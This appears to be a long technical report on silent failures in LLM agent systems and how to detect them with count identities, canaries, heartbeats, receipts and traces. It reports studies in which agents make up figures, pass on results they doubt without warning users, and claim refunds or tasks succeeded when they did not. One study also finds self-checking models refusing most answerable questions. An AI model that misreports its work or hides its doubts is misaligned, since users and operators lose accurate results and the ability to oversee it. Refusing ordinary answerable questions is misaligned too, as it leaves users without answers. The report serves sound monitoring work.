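Wu concludes that an audit prevents known faults from returning but does not predict new ones. The zero is less informative than it looks, because a fault that an existing check caught in time would not have become one of the 15 incidents. The result would therefore be close to zero however good the checks were. To measure how much the checks prevent, Wu would also have to count the faults they stopped. The figure of 12 is more useful because it shows that in most cases the checks missed the fault because no rule covered it, rather than because a relevant rule was badly written.

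The figure of 13 out of 15 is Wu's own assessment, and it includes incidents that the new checks would only partly block. Wu's team found some support for it by deliberately introducing 16 faults into the system, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16, but only after the team had added more checks in response to the first attempt.

How well a lesson prevented the same fault from recurring depended on what was done with it. Some lessons led only to a repair, others to a written rule, and some to a program that searches all of the code for the same mistake. By the end there were 23 rules and 14 such programs. Wu reports that no fault came back once a search program existed for it, although some of those programs had been running for only a few weeks.

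New kinds of silent failure kept appearing at about the same rate throughout the eight weeks, and the repairs caused some of them. For example, a shared function meant to retry failed operations passed on its error codes in a way that made twenty scripts stop halfway without a message. Wu therefore tries to remove an old mechanism before adding a new one. Wu reports that incidents became less frequent in the following five weeks, but warns that other changes may be responsible.

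Wu has published the software that runs the checks as a package called *openclaw-ontology-engine*. It includes programs that search for several of these faults, including log messages mixed into the results, and users supply the rules for their own systems. The package's worked example is a fictional weather bot, and no outside user has yet published comparable figures from a second assistant.

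## Agents that notice a bad result and report it anyway

Wu's assistant reported error messages as news of a platform crisis, and nothing suggested that the model had recognised them as errors. In several experiments from 2026, agents did notice that a result was doubtful, but most still reported it to the user.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compares several ways to stop a wrong number from reaching the user when an agent gets its data from APIs. Warning the agent hardly helped. The paper's own method, SilentGuard, worked much better because the harness controls whether a suspect number gets through.

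### How an API drops part of a question

Suppose an agent queries a catalogue for the number of tissue samples that passed quality control and come from tumours. It sends a filter for each condition, but the documentation gives a slightly wrong name for the tumour filter. Like many servers, this one ignores parameters it does not recognise, so it counts every sample that passed quality control, whether or not it came from a tumour. It returns the total with HTTP status 200, the code for success.

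Dip and colleagues tried plausible mistakes like this on 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. Three of those ten also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a bad date. The researchers could test 14 of the APIs by requesting more records per page than the API allows. Six of them sent fewer records without an error, so data can go missing before the harness clips anything. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

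The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. The wildlife database iNaturalist returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. An agent might question the ChEMBL count, but the iNaturalist count looks plausible.

The 11 of 15 are APIs, not calls. On nine of these APIs, unguarded agents with correct documentation answered 92.1% of questions correctly.

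Commercial services have the same problem. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four nearly identical requests to a service that searches for people by job and employer, and all four returned status 200.

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | no filter | 160,884 |

The service expects a comma in ranges and an abbreviation for "vice president". It reported no matching people when given the full title, and it discarded the size filter when the range had a hyphen, which is why the last two counts are identical.

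Li and colleagues found that whether a bad request produced an error depended on where the provider had stated its rules. When the API's machine-readable description listed the accepted values, all 111 bad requests produced an error, not counting any that the service interpreted correctly anyway. When the values were only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 bad requests failed silently. However, 110 of the 111 errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checks requests before forwarding them, and the researchers are affiliated with Monid. The result is good evidence for checking requests against a machine-readable description, but we can learn little from it about how the providers themselves would have responded.

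Li and colleagues also let twelve models work with such services. In 94 runs, the service's last response contained no rows. The agents tried a different value in only 11 of these runs, and none found the data. One agent searched for people in "information security" and then tried "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service files them under "it". In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that there were no matches, and in 12% it made up a figure.

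### The count identity

A wrong count looks the same as a right one, so nobody can find the fault by inspecting the response. SilentGuard sends extra queries to the same API and checks whether the counts add up. Let *F* be the full filter, *C* its last condition, *F′* the filter without that condition, and *N* the count that the API returns. Every record that meets *F′* either meets *C* or does not, so

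*N*(*F*) + *N*(*F′* and not *C*) = *N*(*F′*)

In the tissue catalogue, *F′* is "passed quality control" and *C* is "comes from a tumour". Suppose 120 samples passed and 50 of those come from tumours. The table gives the counts from a working API and from four faulty ones.

| The API | Passed, tumour | Passed, not tumour | Sum | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works correctly | 50 | 70 | 120 | 120 |
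| ignores the tumour filter | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| adds 1 to every count | 51 | 71 | 122 | 121 |
| also counts "tumour-adjacent" as "tumour" | 58 | 62 | 120 | 120 |

An API that ignores the tumour filter also ignores its negation, so it returns 120 with the filter, with its negation and with no filter. The first two counts should add up to the third, but they add up to 240. This check also exposes the next two faults. It misses the last one because the API makes the same mistake in both queries, and the errors cancel out.

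SilentGuard runs this test for each condition, using two extra queries each time. If a count fails the test, the harness repeats the original call once. If the new count fails too, the harness removes the number from the response and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined. The agent could still guess, so the harness also rejects any final answer that is not a verified count. After two rejections, the harness itself answers "cannot be determined".

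The test can also fail when the count is right. If 10 of the 120 samples have no recorded type, some databases leave them out of both groups, so the two groups add up to 110. The test will also fail if the API cannot process "not", and it can fail if totals in a live database change between queries.

### Warning the agent or withholding the number

To compare remedies, Dip and colleagues built a catalogue of 400 synthetic records and wrote 36 questions about how many records meet two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only counts, so an agent cannot check a filter by reading the records. The researchers introduced six kinds of fault, each lasting the whole run. Seven open-weight models, from the fairly small Phi-4 to the very large Nemotron-3-Ultra, answered every question twice under each fault and twice without any fault.

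| Remedy | Wrong answers with a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| The harness warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the number | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The 74.0% figure understates how often a wrong count misled the agents, because one of the six faults usually did not change the count the agent requested. That fault affects only queries with "not", and agents were wrong in only 6% of its runs. They were wrong in about 88% of runs with the other five faults.

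The success of the third remedy depends heavily on the model. Besides giving permission, its prompt tells the agent that APIs can return wrong data with a success code, and that it should say the count cannot be determined if it cannot confirm the response. The experiment does not test the permission separately from these instructions. With the same prompt but no warning from the harness, 73.3% of answers were wrong, so the agents also needed a specific reason to doubt the number they received.

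A second experiment tested the effects of evidence and enforcement separately. A judge model labelled each result trustworthy or suspect, with or without access to the counts from the extra queries. The harness then either passed the verdict on as advice or blocked the suspect results.

| Wrong answers with a fault | Verdict as advice | Harness blocks suspect results |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the request and response | 71.7% | 70.8% |
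| Judge also sees the extra counts | 71.2% | 6.1% |

With the extra counts, the judge flagged the result in 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of sound ones. When its verdict was only advice, the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs, so detecting the fault did little until the harness acted on it.

Leaving the rejected count visible also led to wrong answers. In one variant, the harness accepted only verified counts but did not remove the rejected count from the response. Wrong answers averaged 8.8% and reached 24.8% for one model. In about half of the wrong answers, the agent had tried other queries until one passed the test, then reported that query's count, even though it answered a different question.

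### Results with frontier models

Dip and colleagues later added three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna.

| Wrong answers with a fault | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and permission | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| SilentGuard | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Without a remedy, Sol gave more wrong answers than the average open model, but it was much better at acting on a warning. Luna did no better with a warning than without one. A developer who relies on warnings would have to test each model they use.

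The researchers also told the three models to run the count test themselves. Wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but when there was no fault, the models answered only 20.4% of questions correctly, compared with 92.1% normally and 98.1% with SilentGuard. They appear to have refused most questions, including those they could have answered.

Warnings from the harness also reduced correct answers in runs without a fault, to 71.8%. This is hard to explain, because the count test raised no false alarms on sound results when the researchers ran it without a model. The researchers did these runs on the internal platform of Genentech, the drug company where they worked, and company policy prevents them from releasing the logs. They also tested models from only one maker.

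### Why agents repeat a figure they doubt

The warnings did affect the open models, whose stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault. But only 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, so most users given a wrong answer would have seen no sign of a problem.

Agents behave the same way with other tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues gave 14 models three tools and altered the results. When the errors were plausible, the agents used the false content in 68.0% of answers based on web search, 40.1% of those based on a helper agent's summaries, and 35.5% of those based on a code tool's calculations. The models often knew the correct answer already. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results. In a smaller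 test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, accepted false search results about half the time.

Two of the 14 models, both from the Qwen family, make their full reasoning available. When they gave the false result of a calculation, their reasoning contained doubts about it in 88% of runs for one model and 96% for the other, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across all the models, only 4.2% of answers with false search or calculation results included a warning to the user. Most of those warnings came from Meta's Muse Glimmer, and without it the share was 1.5%.

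One explanation is that training and scoring reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Dip and colleagues favour this explanation, and the large effect of permission supports it. An agent that has learned to always give a number will give the only one available, even if it doubts that number.

Models may also accept a result because it comes from a tool. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false calculations from different sources. The models adopted 40.2% of them when they came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when they came from the user and 3.8% when they appeared as reference text. However, the models' access to tools also differed between these conditions. With web search, the models accepted false results from the user at least as often as from the tool. Deference to tools can therefore explain the calculation results better than the search results.

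A third possibility is that the agent's instructions do not say what to do when a tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none covered this case. They then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash questions about fictional company records and made every tool call return an unusable result.

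Whether the tool reported the failure had the largest effect on the model's responses. When the tool returned the status "error", the model never made up a value or gave a false excuse under the standard prompt. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out, the model did one or the other in 45.3% of cases. Sethi and colleagues call these responses dishonest, but the category includes repeating an unreadable value as the answer, which requires no intent to deceive.

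When the model had to begin each answer with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. Simply telling the model to check the result lowered the rate only to 6.5%. Giving the model something specific to write instead of an answer seems to help.

That remedy seems to conflict with Dip and colleagues' finding that a cautious prompt alone achieved nothing. The difference is probably whether the model's input showed that something was wrong. A blacked-out or unreadable value is visibly unusable, and the status line prompts the model to act on that. When an API ignores a filter, the count it returns looks like any other number, so nothing in it would lead the model to write FAILED.

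These explanations can all be true at once, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes. They do show that an agent can doubt a tool's result without telling the user, so a developer who sees doubt in a model's reasoning can't assume that the model will report it.

### What SilentGuard gives up

SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving no answer. With a fault present, it returned "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Dip and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of calls were faulty, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong.

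In the tests with a fault, SilentGuard lost 14 correct answers per 100 runs and prevented about 72 wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. This is likely for a medical researcher counting samples, but perhaps not for someone browsing out of curiosity.

The harness can instead recalculate the count by another route. On the six original faults, this automatic repair gave 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones, which looks like a much better trade-off. Dip and colleagues then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness without a model on 216 questions.

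| New faults, 216 questions | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| Automatic repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |

Automatic repair marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so users could not have told them apart from correct answers. SilentGuard's 53 errors all came from faults that keep the identity true. In one of these faults, the API matched word stems instead of whole words, which resembles the "tumour-adjacent" case. The 1.7% rate in the main test therefore applies only to the kinds of fault that the test covered, and a team with unfamiliar APIs should expect a higher rate.

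An API whose false answers are consistent with each other also passes. The researchers built one that inflated every filtered count and adjusted the related counts to match. The full test caught at most 2.8% of its answers, and only a comparison with an independent source could catch the rest.

The harness also cannot test a condition that the agent never sent. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, users asked for certified pre-owned cars, but the documentation listed only "used or new". The service also accepted "cpo", but the agent had no way to know this and searched for used cars in all 23 attempts. The service returned a correct list of used cars, so every identity would hold, even though the user had asked for something narrower.

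Many tools have no suitable identity. Dip and colleagues judged from the documentation of 13 public APIs that 61 of 84 operations allow some exact test. For the rest, a harness can learn patterns from earlier responses, such as that a price is always positive. These patterns can have exceptions, so SilentGuard only warns when a response breaks a pattern. On ToolMaze, an outside benchmark of tasks such as bookings and payments, SilentGuard could use only learned patterns. Agents with SilentGuard completed 36.0% of tasks with silent faults, compared with 32.7% for the best combination of earlier methods.

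Agents can recover when the harness shows them what was wrong with their request. On nine real APIs, with one filter name in the documentation slightly wrong, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Before sending a request, the harness compared its parameter names with the API's published list. This comparison alone did equally well, so the count identity added little. On several of the APIs, the rejection included the list of valid names, so the agent could pick the right one. When the documentation instead gave the wrong date format for a valid filter, the list did not help, and only 2.9% of answers were correct.

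### Agents that claim success they did not achieve

Many agents also change things, such as bookings and orders, and they can report a change they didn't make. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures it in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight models. A program compared the final state of the database with what the customer had asked for.

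The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 36% of these, the closing message claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that was not in the database. In 44%, the agent admitted the problem or handed the customer to a person, and the rest were unclear. False claims of success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

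These are shares of failures, and most conversations succeeded. If the agents claimed success in all 8,146 successful conversations, about 7% of their claims of success were false. Those claims were therefore still informative, but a company that handles thousands of refunds a day could not rely on them alone.

False successes made up 45% of failures in airline conversations and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, for example on their own device. Advani suggests that this kept the agents' reports accurate, but telecoms was the only group of tasks with such a check, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

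Advani also examined coding agents, mostly built on older models, that record "success" or "fail" in a database. The agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs where they recorded a status. This figure excludes two agent designs that write "success" whenever they finish, whatever the outcome, and 3,120 runs that stopped without recording anything.

Asking another model to review the conversation did not help much. Advani tested how well five judge models, with several prompts, could tell false success from real success. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. Like the judge in Dip and colleagues' experiment that saw only the request and response, they had no independent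 evidence of what had happened.

One developer found an even more lopsided pattern with agents that operate a web browser. Two models attempted four small tasks 20 times each. After each run, the harness checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set beforehand and never shown to the agent.

| Failures reported as success, out of 20 | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
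| Log in | 0 | 0 |
| Element count | 18 | 20 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 | 19 |
| Delete to one | 12 | 2 |

Of the 160 runs, 91 ended with a false claim of success, 64 succeeded, and five ran out of steps without a conclusion. No agent reported that it had failed. Claims of success were right only 41% of the time, far less often than in Advani's conversations. Neither model was more reliable on both tasks: gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse at counting and much better at deletion. The developer takes this to mean that reliability depends on the combination of model and task, but acknowledges that the argument rests largely on one row of the table. Nobody else has repeated the experiment.

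A third model, Llama-3.3-70B, often logged in correctly, saw the "Logout" link, noted that the link proved the login had worked, and then clicked it. In 34 of 89 runs, it reported success after logging itself out. The developer at first described this as a general property of browser agents, then built two similar tasks to reproduce it. Neither produced a false success in ten runs, and the developer retracted the claim. The company hosting the model has since withdrawn it, so nobody can rerun the original test on the same service.

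Mistral Small did report a failure when the fault was obvious. When the developer deleted its session halfway through the login task, the login page came back, and the agent reported this in 18 of 20 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash also reported failures when the tool returned an error. However, an operator who relied on these agents to report problems would not have learned about any of the 91 false successes.

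## How silent failures are detected

An operator who can't rely on an agent's own report needs other evidence. Most teams start with tests and error logs, which work best for faults someone expected.

### What tests and error logs miss

Of the 255 bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, 108 were silent. Whether a bug was silent depended largely on what the model had done. When it called a tool with unusable arguments, something usually broke, and only 9 of 62 such bugs were silent. When it ignored an instruction, 54 of 67 were silent, and when it made a false statement, 18 of 20 were. A harness can reject a malformed tool call, but the same checks don't catch a false statement in a well-formed sentence.

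In CrewAI issue 3154, an agent returned what looked like web search results although its search tool had never run. To catch this from the answer alone, a tester would need the correct results in advance. Chen and colleagues propose checking the agent's claims against the record of the run instead. The test fails if the answer contains search results but the record has no search.

Error logs help only if a program registers an error and somebody reads the log. One component of Wu's assistant looked for a file in three places, but the file was in none of them on the machine that ran the assistant. The component switched to a mode without filtering and logged the change, but nobody read the log entry for five days. The unit tests passed because they put the file where the code expected it.

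Tests also cover only the properties that somebody thought to test. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable traces. They looked for code that passed the functional checks but was insecure. A security scanner and a risk score flagged 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170. In one example, an agent had to repair code that built a shell command from a user's input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless input.

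These 170 silent failures are faults in code that agents wrote, not text that a harness lost. They don't give a general failure rate, because the researchers chose tasks to find varied kinds of failure and reviewed only the patches that their tools had flagged. The study is still relevant to lost instructions, because a rule such as "leave the login page alone" is just as likely to have no test.

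### Recording the exact input

The most direct way to find lost text is to save what the harness sends to the model. For each instruction file, the harness records the size on disk, the size it sent, and a *hash* of each version. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the code. In the payments example, the record would show 5,000 bytes on disk, 2,768 bytes sent and two different hashes.

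The comparison has to be with the file on disk, because a harness that cuts the file at the same point every night will produce the same hash each time. The harness should also hash each part of the input separately, because the history grows with every request and changes the hash of the whole.

In the conference talk *Your Agent Didn't Fail. Your Harness Did*, OpenAI engineer Govindarajan (2026) recommends recording everything a run starts with, including the transcript, the stored memory, the version of the rules in force and the available tools. An investigator can then check whether a rule was missing without reconstructing the input from files that have since changed.

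Developers can also save the model's responses and feed them back to the harness to test a repair. In Gemini CLI issue 7223, the model sometimes returned an empty response, often after the harness had loaded many files. The harness then dropped the user's latest message and continued. It could take days for the model to return another empty response, but a test with a saved one reproduces the condition every time. A later version of Gemini CLI retries the request and shows an error if every retry fails.

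An input record can't show whether the model followed a rule, or what happened after the request left the harness, such as clipping at the server. A hash can confirm that a pinned rule is present word for word, but summaries are harder to check because a person or a model has to judge whether the paraphrase preserves the original meaning.

### Canary instructions

A *canary instruction* is a harmless rule added only to show whether the text around it reached the model. For example, the last line of an instruction file might be "End every report with the word heron", and a small program checks each report for that word. If the word is missing, the end of the file may not have loaded.

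A canary can also detect clipping at the server, which an input record can't, because the model can follow the rule only if the rule reached it. A canary requires no access to the harness's internals, so it works with products whose input the user can't inspect.

A canary's position in a file determines what it can detect. One at the end works for Codex, which keeps the beginning of a file that exceeds the budget. OpenClaw's early truncation kept both ends and cut the middle, so a canary on the last line would have survived while the rules above it were lost. Each file also needs its own word, because a word shared with the root file could still appear when the payments file is missing.

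The agent may also copy "heron" from another source, such as its earlier reports, after the instruction has gone. This is less likely if the instruction asks for a word that depends on the date, chosen from a list in the same part of the file.

A summary made during compaction could keep the canary but drop a ban on deleting files, since different kinds of instruction survive at different rates. The model can also overlook a canary in its input. If this happened in 2% of runs, a nightly agent would produce a false alarm about every 50 nights. Waiting for two failures in a row would reduce that to about one pair of nights in 2,500, if the lapses are independent, but it would delay every genuine alarm by a day.

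### Comparing declared and runtime settings

A canary shows whether text arrived, but it can't show that the agent is using a different model or that a job is no longer on the schedule. A program can detect these changes by comparing the declared settings with those in force, as Wu's does with the job list and the crontab.

The program must read the value from the running system. Searching the configuration file for "maximum 12 tools" only confirms that somebody wrote the limit down. Wu requires critical rules to pass checks at two or more levels, because text searches alone had missed changes in behaviour. For the tool limit, one check could read the configuration and another could count the tools in a real request.

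An overwritten settings file or a changed default would still pass this comparison. A third copy would reveal either change if it contains the values the team approved and neither the agent nor its updater can write to it. It should include even the values that match the maker's defaults. A team that had written down "effort: high" in February could have found the difference when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default in March.

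### Heartbeats

The usual alarm depends on the failing program to send it, and a program that has stopped can't send anything. A heartbeat reverses this arrangement. The job sends a signal whenever it completes a run, and a separate program raises an alarm when the signal is late. (OpenClaw uses the same word for the prompts it sends its model every half hour.)

In Wu's system, the monitoring program regularly updates a heartbeat file, and an independent job checks the file's age. Wu added this check after the monitor had stopped for seven days without anyone noticing. Wu also requires alarms to use a channel that does not depend on the failing part, since a WhatsApp alert, for example, would not arrive if the WhatsApp gateway were down.

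A job should send its heartbeat as late as possible. A signal at the start confirms only that the job began, and a signal from a background process may continue while the real work is stuck, as in the simplest gray failure. Govindarajan describes agents whose processes stay alive while they wait for a tool result that can never arrive, for example because the connection dropped. New messages queue up behind the waiting run. He recommends a deadline for every run and every tool call, so that each one ends in a recorded success, failure, timeout or cancellation.

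If a job normally takes between 20 and 50 minutes, an alarm after 30 minutes without a heartbeat will often be false, while an alarm after three hours gives the fault more time to do harm. A heartbeat that arrives on time shows only that the job finished, and an agent that has lost half its instructions can also finish on time.

### Receipts

A *receipt* is a record, written by the harness, that an action took effect. In Govindarajan's example, a user asks the assistant to remember a customer refund. The assistant confirms, and its reply arrives normally, but the harness never saves the exchange, so the refund is missing from the model's input on the next turn. He bases the example on an OpenClaw fault in which some replies reached the user on Telegram without entering the stored history.

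He also describes the reverse, in which OpenClaw's message tool reported success but no message appeared on the user's screen. For this reason, he distinguishes three records:

| Record | What it establishes | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the agent wrote | "I have noted the refund" |
| Tool result | What one component reported | The memory tool returned "ok" |
| Receipt | What took effect where it matters | The harness read the saved refund back from storage |

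A receipt should also record any missing confirmation. Otherwise "the tool returned ok" can become "the customer has the message" as the information passes between steps.

Comparing an agent's claims with its receipts would expose many of the false successes in customer service, such as when an agent confirms a refund that is not in the database. It might also prevent some harm from false approvals in summaries. Govindarajan recommends storing each approval with the exact action, its arguments and an expiry time. A harness that checks this record before acting would block an action whose approval appears only in the summary.

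Receipts don't show whether an action was right. An agent that has lost the rule against deleting email would produce a correct receipt for every deleted message. A receipt can also go out of date. In another of Govindarajan's examples, two processes load the same list of tasks. One marks a refund follow-up as dismissed and saves the list. The other then marks an invoice follow-up as completed and saves its own copy, which restores the refund follow-up. A receipt for the first change would be correct when the harness wrote it, but only a later check of the list would show that the change had been lost.

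### What OpenTelemetry traces record

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its traces consist of *spans*, each describing one operation, such as a model call or a tool execution. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines which details these spans should contain, so that tools from different makers can read them. The table follows the version from April 2026.

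| Information | In the trace by default? |
|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | Yes |
| Temperature and limit on output length | Yes |
| Number of input, output and cached tokens | Yes |
| Reason the model stopped writing | Yes |
| Type of error | Only if the operation failed |
| System instructions and messages | No, the user has to opt in |
| Name of each tool called | Yes |
| Tool definitions, arguments and results | No, the user has to opt in |
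| Text that the harness dropped before the call | No field for it |

OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts by default because they are often long and can contain sensitive data. Copilot in the VS Code editor follows this advice, and users must turn on a setting called `captureContent` to record full prompts and responses, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. Text capture is also off by default in Apache Airflow, a program that schedules data jobs, according to its documentation page *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)*.

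The conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that they still had development status and no official release on 21 August.

A trace can reveal some faults even if it contains no text. It records both the model the harness requested and the model that answered, so a mismatch is visible. It also records whether the model stopped because it reached the length limit, in which case its last tool call may be incomplete. The count of cached tokens should have fallen in sessions affected by Claude Code's caching fault in spring 2026. But the April version has no general field for reasoning effort, so a standard trace could have missed the change from high to medium.

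Token counts are less useful for finding a truncated file. The 2,232 bytes missing from the payments file are roughly 560 tokens, less than 2% of a 30,000-token request. An ordinary difference in the length of the user's message could hide the loss.

Switching on text capture helps only if someone knows what to look for. Suppose the harness cuts the last rule from a file before calling the model. The trace records every message the model received, every tool call and every result. It contains neither the rule nor any sign that the rule is missing, because the cut came before the first operation the trace covers. The cut also causes no error in the model call. To find the omission, an investigator has to compare the trace with the original file.

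An investigator could also make the opposite mistake and blame the harness for losing a rule that the model received but ignored. The conventions allow recording software to shorten or filter long messages, so a rule that reached the model may be missing from the trace. Recording the original size and hash of each message before shortening it would settle the question, but the April conventions have no standard field for this on model calls, so a team would have to add its own.

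### People and models that read the output

In Wu's study, people reading the assistant's messages found about 70% of the silent failures. Readers can notice that a report is shallow, repetitive or missing without a predefined rule. But they are poor at detecting violations that don't affect the output, and they may have stopped reading by the time something goes wrong.

A second model can read every report every night. Wu cites research in which strong models agreed with people's preferences between answers more than 80% of the time, but judging which answer is better is easier than noticing that an instruction has disappeared. Reviewers in agent teams did badly at a comparable task. In the study of insecure code, 115 of the 170 confirmed failures came from systems with several agents. Most of these systems included a reviewer, but Bai and colleagues found that it rarely flagged the weakness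 and tended to check whether the code worked.

All the agents in that study used the same model, so a reviewer may have had the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code. A different model might help, but the study did not test this. The information the reviewer receives probably matters more. A reviewer that reads only the final report has the same information as the user. If it also gets the complete instruction file from disk and the receipts, it can notice when the agent has changed something a rule protects.

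### Sabotage tests

A *sabotage test* deliberately causes the fault that a check is supposed to find. The team removes a job from the schedule or adds 3,000 bytes to an instruction file, waits for the alarm, and then undoes the change. If no alarm arrives, the check does not work.

Wu's team does this for every new check, which is how it discovered the 67 empty ones. It also found checks that searched the code for a required phrase and matched their own text, so they passed even if the phrase appeared nowhere else. Reading a check's code might not reveal this flaw, but removing the phrase from the program and running the check does.

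The test should continue until the alert appears on somebody's phone, because a check may detect the missing job and write an alert that a filter then suppresses. The test should also run on the machine that does the real work, or on a close copy, because several of Wu's faults occurred on macOS but not on the Linux system used for development. Sabotaging a live system is risky because someone can forget to undo the change.

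A sabotage test covers only faults that somebody has thought of. For example, testing for a missing job can confirm that the alarm for it works, but won't reveal that nobody has built an alarm for a changed model.

### One nightly agent and three faults

A hypothetical shop illustrates how the methods differ in speed. Its agent starts at 02:00 each night, corrects errors in the day's orders and emails a report at 02:40, which a manager reads at 09:00 on workdays. The last line of the agent's instruction file is a rule never to change an order that the courier has collected.

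The shop has set up these checks:

- Before the first model call, the harness compares the sizes and hashes of the instructions with the files on disk.
- At 02:45, a program looks for the canary word in the report and treats a missing report as a failure.
- At 03:00, a program compares the report with the receipts for changed orders.
- The job sends a heartbeat to another machine after the mail server accepts the report. If none arrives by 03:15, that machine sends a text message.
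- At 03:30, a second model reads the report, the receipts and the complete instruction file.
- At 06:00, a program compares the approved settings with the last recorded request, and the job list with the scheduler.

Three faults occur in different weeks. A colleague lengthens the instruction file, which pushes its last lines past the size limit. An update lowers the default reasoning effort. Finally, the job disappears from the scheduler's table. The times below are measured from 02:00 on the first affected night.

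| Method | Truncated file | Lowered effort | Stopped job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input record | At once | Recorded, no alarm | No alarm |
| Canary | 45 minutes | No alarm | 45 minutes |
| Receipts | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Heartbeat | No alarm | No alarm | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Second model | 1.5 hours, once the agent breaks the rule | Perhaps never | No alarm |
| Settings comparison | No alarm | 4 hours | 4 hours |
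| Manager | When a customer or the courier complains | Perhaps weeks | 7 hours, or 55 if it stops on a Saturday |

The input record is the only method that can prevent all the damage from the truncated file, because the harness can stop the run before it starts. By the time the canary check runs, the agent may already have changed orders that the courier has collected. Checking the file's size when the colleague saves it would be even better, because a check at 14:00 would give the shop 12 hours to shorten the file before the next run.

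The second model detects the truncation only on a night when the agent breaks the lost rule. If no collected order contains an error for two weeks, the fault stays hidden that long. The receipts don't reveal the fault, because the agent accurately reports the orders it changed. Once another method has found it, though, the receipts show the shop which orders to correct.

The comparison reveals the lowered effort only because the approved settings include an effort value. Without that value, the shop would depend on the manager noticing that the reports had become worse, and she might blame a difficult week.

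The stopped job produces no request, receipt or trace, so a check that looks for errors in these records finds none. The canary check is the quickest here because it expects a report every night, but if it runs on the same computer as the agent, a power failure would stop both. The heartbeat is half an hour slower but would still work during a power failure, because its alarm comes from another machine.

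Together, the input record, the settings comparison and the heartbeat would find all three faults within four hours. None of them would detect a case where the model received the courier rule and ignored it. To handle that case, the shop needs the second model or, better, a check in the harness that blocks changes to collected orders.

### Privacy, storage and ignored alarms

Full input records contain whatever the agent reads, including the shop's customers' names and addresses. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the trace. An engineer can then investigate a slow request without seeing any customer's address.

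Deleting the text after a few weeks reduces the privacy risk but also removes evidence. Anthropic could confirm in August that a test had reached the internet in January because it still had the transcripts. Sizes and hashes contain much less personal information, so a team can often keep them longer. They show when an instruction file changed, but not what changed. Hashes don't fully protect short or predictable text, because anyone can hash a list of likely phone numbers and look for a match.

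The storage needed depends on how the harness saves its requests. If a session grows evenly to 100,000 tokens over 100 requests, at four characters per token, saving every request in full takes about 20 MB, because each one repeats nearly all of the previous one. Saving only what each request adds takes about 0.4 MB, but the harness would also have to record exactly what it removed or replaced at each compaction, or nobody could reconstruct the later requests.

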